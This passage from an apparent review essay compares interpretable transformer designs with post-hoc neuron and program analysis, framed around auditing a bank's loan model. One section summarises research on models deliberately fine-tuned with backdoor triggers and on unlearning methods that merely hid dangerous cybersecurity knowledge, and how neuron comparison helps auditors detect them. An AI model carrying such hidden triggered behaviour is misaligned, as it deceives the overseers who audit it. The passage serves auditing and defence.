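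Looser attention would remove some of the limits. For example, a head that ranks positions by a score could find the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. But for each query value, the printed program would then have to include a ranking of all the possible keys instead of a single key. With 16 keys, that takes about 44 bits per query value instead of 4.

### Programs that training does not find

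Friedman and colleagues compared their programs with standard transformers on the RASP tasks, then doubled the maximum length and the vocabulary from 8 to 16. They searched over the number of layers and heads for both kinds of model. Standard transformers did better on all but the two histogram tasks, where the built-in counting heads may have given the programs an advantage. Both kinds of model got worse as the tasks grew, but the programs declined much faster and were more than 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting.

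Friedman and colleagues attribute most of this to training, because for many of the tasks a person can write a perfect program in the same format. Reversal needs only two layers with one head each. The first head finds the end of the sequence, an MLP layer computes the opposite position, and the second head fetches the token there. This program works at any length, but the best learned program for sequences of up to eight tokens used three layers of eight heads and was still not perfect.

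To find out where training goes wrong, they set parts of this solution by hand and trained the rest on sequences of up to 16 tokens. A head's gates determine which variables it reads, and its predicate matrix determines which values match. The inner weights of the MLP layer and the final classifier always started from random values.

| Parts that also started at random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
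|---|---|
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Gates of the MLP layer | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Predicate matrix of the first head | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Gates of the first head | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Predicate matrix of the second head | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Gates of the second head | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| All of these | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one attention component starts at random, which holds for three of the four components but not for the first head's predicate matrix. When that matrix started at random, one run reached 99.1 percent, and the other two did about as well as the worst run with everything set by hand. It may be easier to learn because every row has the same correct answer, the end of the sequence, while the rows of the second head's matrix all need different ones. Leaving only the second head's gates to training gave worse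 results than leaving everything to it. A correct part apparently helps training little until the parts that depend on it are correct too.

Lai-Dang and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a new training method and more flexible heads. Their programs reversed short sequences almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to 83.11 percent when the sequences were twice as long and to 59.35 percent when the vocabulary was doubled as well. Training therefore still fails to find a solution, even though one fits in two layers. On sorting, however, their programs beat standard transformers at every size tested, with 87.6 percent accuracy at the largest.

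### Text tasks where structure cost nothing

At labelling names in news articles, the best Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the best standard transformer. Most of the difference came from recall, the share of real names that the model found, which was 71.8 percent for the program and 62.7 percent for the transformer. When Lai-Dang and colleagues reran the comparison, the original kind of program again scored higher, with 75.8 to the transformer's 66.6.

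Both models learned from about 14,000 sentences. With so little data, a standard transformer can easily memorise chance patterns in the training set. The constraints may have kept the program from doing this, although neither team tested that explanation. Both models started from ready-made word vectors, but neither had any further pretraining on large amounts of text, which is where standard transformers get most of their language ability. The result shows that a readable model can outperform a standard transformer when both learn from a small dataset.

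Friedman and colleagues also tested four kinds of text classification. Their simplest baseline looks only at which words occur and ignores their order.

| Task | Word baseline (%) | Standard transformer (%) | Transformer Program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
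| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

On the review and subjectivity tasks, even the word baseline beat the standard transformer, so a more powerful model has almost nothing to gain there. Question classification is a better test, and the program scored 3 points below the standard transformer on it. But in the rerun by Lai-Dang and colleagues, the program scored 0.8 points higher, so a gap of this size may depend on the details of training.

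### Why sparse weights need so much computing power

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that their weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as standard models of similar ability. This seems odd at first, because multiplications by zero can be skipped. A 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, and if one in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 4,200 multiplications are needed.

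Current chips gain little speed from zero weights. Most of a graphics processor's arithmetic power is in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units that could skip the zeros perform about 60 trillion. But Gao and colleagues found that the flexible units are faster when less than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero. Another option is to force at least two weights in every group of four to be zero, a pattern that some chips can exploit. This at most doubles the speed, and the gain was usually smaller in Gao and colleagues' tests.

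After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. Any of those zeros might become large enough to keep after the next step, so the procedure computes an update for every weight, including those it will set back to zero, and stores running averages for all of them. The models also become sparse only gradually, so much of the training would take a lot of compute even on a chip designed for sparse matrices.

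Better software could reduce the penalty, and Gao and colleagues list several ideas, such as computing fewer of the unnecessary updates. They do not expect to eliminate the penalty, because a chip that can route any number to any multiplier needs space for the wiring, which leaves less space for the multipliers.

Sparsity also reduces capability. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights predict text less well but have smaller circuits. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but training on more text generally does not, because it improves predictions while making the circuits bigger. So far, Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

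### What Steerling-8B gave up

A concept layer takes far less compute to run. The one in Steerling-8B holds about 4 percent of the parameters, and the compute formulas from Madsen and colleagues imply that it adds roughly 3 percent to the work per token. The layer's share shrinks as the rest of the model grows, because the list of concepts stays the same size. In a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, the layer makes up 89 percent of the total, and in the largest current models it would be below 1 percent. These figures leave out the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts.

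To measure the effect on ability, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer. They did this both for ordinary models that predict the next token and for models that restore hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does. For each of several computing budgets C, they varied the size of the model and the amount of text to find the lowest loss. They then fitted the curve

lowest loss = a × C^α

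where a more negative α means that the loss falls faster.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Restores hidden tokens | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

Madsen and colleagues describe the cost of the concept layer as a "small, fixed" offset that does not grow with scale. But the offset is in the exponent, so the gap between the curves changes with scale. Taken literally, the curves would eventually cross, and models with a concept layer would then predict text better than models without one. Madsen and colleagues consider the steeper slopes of the concept-layer models misleading. In the smallest models, the concept layer is several times larger than the rest of the network, which makes these models unusually bad and exaggerates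 the improvement with scale.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude reported. Its budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The models without concepts used at most 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling-8B used 760 times that. The experiments give no sign that the penalty for using concepts grows with scale, but they cannot establish how large it is at 8 billion parameters.

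Another test predicted Steerling-8B's loss from the small models. A curve that accounts for model size, amount of text and a minimum possible loss gave 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. This suggests that builders can plan such models. The test does not measure the concept layer's effect on loss, because every model used for the prediction had that layer.

Predictions of the model's readability were less consistent. All four interpretability measures improved with compute in the small models. A curve based on compute alone predicted a score of 2.16 for the dependence between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better. Steerling-8B did better, at 1.55. But a curve that treats model size and amount of text separately, and fits the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. By that standard, Steerling-8B separated its named and unnamed concepts much less well than expected.

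### Benchmarks against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B, before instruction tuning, with six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent, about 6 points below the other models' average of 57.8 percent. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3).

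The concept layer may account for all of this gap or none of it. The other models had different training data and more compute, and the compute alone could explain the whole gap. Training choices unrelated to concepts also hurt Steerling-8B. Its first training stage included little mathematics and code, and towards the end hid so many tokens that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Further training repaired much of the damage.

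The gap widened after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on six tests, 26 percent lower than the 45.4 percent average of five tuned competitors. Before tuning, its average had been 10 percent lower than theirs. The two rounds used different tests and each developer tuned its model differently, so this does not show that concept layers interfere with instruction tuning. But a bank would use the tuned model, and "within 10 percent" is too optimistic for that model.

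In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues tested one constraint by training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the remainder, the part that no concept accounts for. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings to a short text, was about 36 percent with the remainder and 31 percent without it. Guessing gives 25 percent, so removing the remainder cut the model's advantage over guessing by almost half.

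### Where simple models are accurate enough

Rudin and colleagues argue that many problems have simple models as accurate as any black box. They reason that a dataset often allows a great many models with nearly the same accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Their three-rule alternative to COMPAS, built from a table of criminal records in Florida, is an example.

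Rearrest is also hard to predict from such a table because much depends on events that no column records, so a more complicated model has little more to learn. The film reviews in the experiments of Friedman and colleagues are similar, since counting words did as well as a transformer. In general language modelling, by contrast, the scaling experiments of Madsen and colleagues found that every increase in compute lowered the loss, so a larger model was reliably better and a simple one could not match it.

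A bank that decides on loans from a table of incomes, debts and repayment records has good reason to try a simple model first, because it may perform as well as a complex one. But if the bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters, replacing that model with three rules would lose much of its capability.

### Whether cost rises with the amount of structure

At first sight, the more of a network the builder constrains, the more it costs:

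| Design | What the builder constrains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | One layer near the output, with a remainder | About 3% more work per token; effect on ability unclear |
| The same design without the remainder | One layer that everything must pass through | About 5 points on HellaSwag in a small model |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Every weight matrix | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
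| Transformer Program | Everything each part reads, computes and writes | From nothing on small text tasks to over 50 points on algorithms |

This ordering is weak evidence, because the models differ in size, task and the measure used for lost capability or added compute. Comparisons within a single design are more reliable, and two of them support the pattern. The concept model performed worse without the remainder, and the sparse models got worse as more weights were removed.

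How much a constraint hurts performance depends on whether it removes something the task needs, as well as on how much of the network it covers. Transformer Programs are the most constrained of these models, yet they beat standard transformers at labelling names. Removing their counting heads constrained them further and ruined their accuracy on the double histogram task, but made sorting slightly more accurate. For a model with one narrow job, a builder can often choose constraints that do little harm. A general language model does so many things that almost any strict constraint will interfere with some of them.

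OpenAI, which develops some of the most capable models, has published the weights of its sparse transformers, but these are small research models that complete Python code. Gao and colleagues write that training a readable frontier model this way would be infeasible. They propose the more modest goal of building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Researchers could study these for recurring patterns and then look for the same patterns in standard models. Large developers have widely adopted another structured design, the mixture of experts, but for its efficiency rather than to make models readable.

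## How well standard transformers can be read after training

Designed structure is worth adding only if an auditor can learn more from it than from a standard transformer. That advantage became harder to take for granted in 2026, when researchers extracted short programs from small transformers with no special design and wrote usable descriptions of single neurons in a language model with 35 billion parameters.

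### Decompiling a trained transformer

Tracr turns RASP programs into weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small transformers in the ordinary way, then translated the weights into a dialect of RASP.

The translation starts by rewriting the network without changing what it computes. Before the first layer, the vector at position i is a sum of two terms:

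x(i) = E · token(i) + P · pos(i)

Here token(i) and pos(i) are lists of 0s with a single 1 that marks the token or the position, and the matrices E and P turn them into vectors. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a query from one by a key from the other. Each position's vector has a token term and a position term, so the score splits into four parts, each with its own table: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The token-with-token table has one row per query token and one column per key token, so a person can read its labels no matter how many dimensions the residual stream has. This table resembles the predicate matrix of a Transformer Program, except that its entries can be any number and the head adds up all four tables.

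The same rewriting works for later layers, but the number of terms grows quickly. A model with four heads per layer has 11 variables after the first layer, so each head in the second layer has 121 pairs of variables to compare. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became a 56-line program, and a four-layer model became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

The rewriting is exact only if the network's rescaling step always multiplies by the same constant, which is far from true in current language models. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can make language models meet this condition with little loss of performance, but an auditor who did this would be reading an altered copy of the model.

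To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues learn which parts they can remove without changing the model's predictions much. They then try to replace the remaining tables with standard ones, such as "the key equals the query". They accept a program if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counts in training. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which average the tokens in the string and give the highest score to the token with the largest share.

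Another extracted program sorts a list by writing out its numbers from smallest to largest. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, the model must produce 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker. At the separator, the head attends to the smallest number. At each later number, the head's table gives the highest scores to slightly larger numbers, so from 9 it attends mostly to 10, and an element-wise step picks the strongest value in the resulting blend. No number in the list is larger than 15, so at 15 attention spreads out, no value is clearly strongest, and the same step produces the end marker.

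A reader can summarise this method as "find the next larger number". Friedman and colleagues built their model to be readable, but the sorting program they printed from it had about 300 lines and no recognisable method. Their model had the harder task of filling every position at once, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the unconstrained model has the clearer algorithm, which somewhat weakens the case for designed structure.

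A third program handles strings of brackets nested at most four deep. It averages the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. Another opening bracket is allowed if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the start token's share:

| String so far, after the start token | Opening share | Closing share | Start share | What may come next |
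|---|---|---|---|---|
| (() | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Opening or closing bracket |
|() | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Opening bracket or the end |
| (((( | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | Closing bracket |

As the string grows, the contributions of each bracket and the start token to the average shrink by the same factor, so the comparison stays correct. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model instead compares an average with a fixed threshold, and it failed on long lists.

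Huang and colleagues expected to find short programs only in models that had learned a general method. To test whether a model had learned one, they trained it on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and checked whether it still worked on inputs of 51 to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and copying, and others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

| Kind of task | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
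|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues see the failures on the right as informative, because a model that relies on many special cases has no short program to find. But decompiling also failed on five models that did work on longer inputs. One of them, which handled brackets nested at most three deep, couldn't be decompiled because its rescaling step could not be replaced by a constant, although the model for depth four was decompiled successfully. So when decompiling fails, an auditor can't tell whether the model relies on many special cases or the tool has reached its limits.

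These results weaken the claim that structured models are easier to audit, at least for small models with one well-defined task. A builder who trains such a model normally may still be able to decompile it into a short program. But the builder can't know in advance whether this will work, and the models that decompile worst are the ones an auditor has most reason to examine. A Transformer Program, by contrast, can be printed as code even when it has learned a bad method, and the code shows that method.

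If the postcode changed one loan decision in twenty, pruning could also delete every trace of it, and the program would still pass the 90 percent threshold. Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program. They think it may contain short sub-programs for particular tasks, such as the pair of copying and matching heads that their method recovered automatically from a model that copies strings.

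### Python programs for attention heads

A looser approach already works on language models. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to write code that imitates the attention heads of other language models. They recorded where each head attends in a set of children's stories, kept the strongest 2.5 percent of the attention weights, and gave Claude a summary. For each head, Claude wrote candidate Python functions to predict its attention from the text alone, then revised the best one once after seeing its errors. Running this on the 1,664 heads of four models cost about $150.

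To score a program, they compared its attention matrix Â with the real one, A:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose a head puts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention on three tokens, and the program puts all of it on the first. Adding up the smaller of the two values for each token gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, so the fit improved with model size. The fit was worse for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens.

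The best program for a head was usually one that Claude had written for a different head, including for 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2. Many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token, so one generic program fits a lot of them.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' own attention with programs and ran the models. Replacing the best-fitting quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by as little as 16 percent. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000 percent after 5 to 10 percent of heads were replaced. Deleting the heads is a fairer comparison. In TinyLlama, deletion did no more harm than replacement for roughly the first quarter of heads. In GPT-2, multiple-choice results differed little between the two methods until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. Much of the early success therefore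 comes from heads that barely affect the model's performance, and the programs show their value only on the heads replaced after those.

Even an accurate program of this kind describes only what a head attends to, while what the head copies still depends on the model's weights. An auditor could learn that a head attends from the last word of a loan application to the postcode without learning what information it copies. With an overlap of 0.79, the program might also miss weak attention to the postcode. In a Transformer Program, the printed rule for a head exactly describes both what it attends to and what it copies. So far, programs that describe standard transformers do little to weaken the case for designed structure, although they take few enough resources for an auditor to use as a first survey.

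### Whether neurons were readable all along

If superposition spreads every concept over many neurons, studying neurons one by one is hopeless, and builders have a strong reason to design networks that avoid superposition. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in real networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of that evidence.

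Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In another case, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing it there for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination. The cat and car neuron has an ordinary explanation too. It detects a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

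InceptionV1's last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broad categories such as cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead lead neurons in a small network to respond to unrelated things.

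This doesn't contradict the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, which used features designed to be unrelated. Concepts in photographs and text have much in common, and a network with limited capacity can merge similar ones.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A neuron in a current model of this kind computes

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

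and adds activation × w to the residual stream. Training sets the vectors g, u and w, x is the current state of the stream, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the stream in the direction w or in the opposite direction. Cammarata describes these two "poles" separately. By his estimate, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

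Some of the difference comes from better tools. An automated tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic also had unrelated functions. The tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". But some of the difference depends on how people count. Cammarata says the figure changes with how many weak activations one includes and with what one treats as a single thing, and warns against reading it as precise.

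When a neuron does several things, Cammarata mostly finds that each addition is related to the previous one, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. This pattern is reassuring for someone trying to understand a network, but less so for an auditor. A neuron in a loan model might first detect high salaries, then well-paid professions, and then the postcodes where those professionals live. It would count as having one main job with related offshoots, even though the postcodes are what the regulator is looking for.

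The essay divided researchers. The same news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. The idea was not entirely new, because Transluce, a research organisation, had shown in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

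### Testing the claim on one model

Three weeks later, Goodfire published measurements that partly weakened Potts's complaint. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the strongest activations in the experts the router chose and set the rest to zero. In each layer this left 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8 percent, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

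They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than any other. Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A language model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
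- Another test switched the neuron off and put back activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a repair could at best undo.
- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates a neuron, so the 95 percent figure is weak evidence that a description can separate postcodes from other addresses. The written texts are better evidence, because somebody with a wrong idea of what activates a neuron would be unlikely to write a text that exceeds its highest recorded activation.

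Goodfire's descriptions are the most serious challenge to concept layers because they apply to neurons throughout the network, in a model that Alibaba trained for other purposes. Steerling-8B has named concepts at only one layer, and Guide Labs had to label its training text to get them. Goodfire's descriptions are reconstructions, so an auditor has to test each one before relying on it, but Steerling-8B's labels turned out to need the same testing.

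The 2.9 percent rise is what a builder would expect from using nearly 40 percent less compute, based on the curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to small standard models. It is also an average over general text. Loan applications make up a tiny share of such text, so the discarded activations could matter a great deal to loan decisions without changing the average. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. Rare uses of a neuron are a related risk. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but on rare occasions about tornadoes, and they acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

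### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher:

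| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The model Goodfire chose also looks sparser than it is. Besides the experts the router selects, it has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Goodfire left untouched. With the shared expert counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12 percent for the same loss, which is still well above 7.8 percent.

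Some of the selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router. An expert receives only the tokens routed to it, so its neurons respond to a narrow range of tokens whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not test Goodfire's model this way, and notes that that model's router depends much less on the input token.

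How much this helps the case for designed structure depends on whether a person or software does the reading. A loan application of 500 tokens would involve about 143 million neuron activations in the largest Gemma 3 model, more than any person could inspect. Software can search descriptions of them for any that relate to places. It would find the obvious candidates, but the auditor would then have to establish that no combination of the others has the same effect. That step gets harder as models grow, whereas searching a printed program for "postcode" finds every use of the word however long the program is.

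### Harmful text and hidden behaviour

Describing a neuron by what activates it can miss how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who are affiliated with Anthropic, also examined outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the Bible. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

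Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an auditor would not need a new dictionary for each layer. Facts are still spread across neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. If a model stores its knowledge of a neighbourhood this way, an auditor could recognise the neurons involved, but switching off one or two would not be a good test of whether the neighbourhood matters.

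*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected such text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A regulator who has labelled examples and only wants to catch harmful text would therefore usually do better to train a classifier, while neurons are more useful when nobody knows what to label.

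Shone and Dunlap studied hidden behaviour in models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave, for example through a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find what the fine-tuning had added. The comparison works because fine-tuning largely reuses what neurons already do. A bank could therefore compare its fine-tuned model with the original part by part even if the model is a standard transformer, although this had seemed to be an advantage of models with a printable listing. However, the auditor needs a copy of the original model, and the comparison shows where to look but doesn't establish that nothing else has changed.

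Shone and Dunlap also examined public models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much as fine-tuning had hidden Jain and colleagues' letter-counting program. Examining the models' neurons helped to explain how the methods did this. An auditor checking a bank's claim that its model no longer uses postcodes could use the same kind of examination as a second test, besides reverse fine-tuning.

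Other tools don't depend on neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe another model's internal states in words. Agents with this tool did better in scored auditing exercises.

### Interference weights

Knowing what every neuron means would still leave the connections between them. If one part of a transformer writes the vector w into the residual stream and a later part reads the stream with the vector r, the strength of the direct link between them is

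virtual weight = r · w

This number isn't stored in the model, but anyone can calculate it for any two parts. It is zero only if the vectors are at right angles, and the stream has too few dimensions for all of them to be at right angles to each other. In the toy network that stored five features like the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A part that writes one feature therefore affects a part that reads its neighbour with a strength of cos 72°, or about 0.31, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers call a link that arises this way an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model.

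Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures such links in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates it using more readable units. They then calculated all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, units and outputs.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the last token, "E", follows "IN". Yet the largest direct link from "IN" to any output is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. An auditor who read the weights in order of size would start with a connection that has no function. To find the ones that matter, the researchers used two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, and

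helpfulness = loss without the weight − loss with it

so a harmful weight has a negative value. The link to "utions" is harmful but about a thousand times less effective than the strongest links from "IN", because other parts of the model outvote it. When the researchers sorted the links by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

Size can also mislead in the other direction. One unit is active at line breaks and, more weakly, on certain kinds of blank space. A reader would expect those blank-space tokens to switch the unit off, because their links to it are among its most strongly negative.

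Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1 percent on average. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1 nats, or about 10 percent, and still left about 50 million virtual weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. The helpful virtual weights alone outnumber the original parameters, though the researchers suspect that a better choice of units would reduce their number.

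Suppose an auditor finds a large virtual weight from a postcode to the word "deny". It may be interference that never affects a decision, while a tiny weight elsewhere may affect one. To find out which weights matter, the auditor has to run the model on data, and the result holds only for data of that kind. A link that other parts of the model outweigh in ordinary text could still change a close loan decision. Better descriptions of neurons do not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the links between them. If the builder has blocked every route from the postcode to the decision, those links are exactly zero for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in the auditor's data.

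## Whether readable structure helps an auditor

Three questions cover much of what a regulator might ask about the bank's loan model. Does it use the applicant's postcode? Is there any application that would lead to a given result, such as approval for someone with no income? Does it do anything nobody asked for, such as favouring clients of one estate agent?

| Question | Printed program | Standard transformer |
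|---|---|---|
| Does it use this input? | Trace the variable through the code | Change the input and compare the outputs |
| Can any allowed input produce this output? | Run every input, or have a solver search for one | Run every input if there are few enough, otherwise look for examples |
| Does it do something nobody asked for? | Read all of the code | Question the model and search its internals for clues |

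### Tracing one input

An auditor reading a printed program can rule out the postcode if the code doesn't use it, directly or through other variables, to compute the decision. If the code does use it, the postcode may still have no effect. For example, a variable that depends on the postcode could add the same amount to the scores for "approve" and "deny". To find out whether the postcode ever changes a decision, the auditor has to change it and run the program, as with any other model.

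The auditor also has to confirm that the bank runs the printed program and not a network from an earlier stage of training. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* describes an addition model that got 90.5 percent of its answers entirely right partway through training, when its choices were still blended. The program printed from it at that point got 14.2 percent entirely right.

Auditors test a standard transformer mainly by changing its input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automated this method. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and 26 of its 30 responses gave the wrong range for the function's results. When an AI agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through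 the arithmetic. The agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each unexpected behaviour, at a total cost of one or two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's internal states could help predict the results of these experiments. A second agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it could use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoders explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. A printed program contains much of this missing causal information.

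This result matters most for claims about all applicants, because a real auditor could test a claim about a single application by making the edit and checking the output.

### Running every input

Suppose the loan form has eight fields with eight options each. That allows 8⁸ = 16,777,216 different applications, and at 10,000 a second a computer could run them all through the model in 28 minutes. The auditor would then know whether any applicant without income gets a loan. Comparing every group of eight applications that differ only in postcode would show whether postcode ever changes the decision. These checks don't require readable code, so they work just as well on a standard transformer.

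The sorting task of Friedman and colleagues is about this size, with sequences of up to eight tokens from a vocabulary of eight. Their program for labelling names in news articles reads up to 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10,000³² = 10¹²⁸ inputs of the full length. Making the code readable does not reduce that number, and a computer checking a trillion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰.

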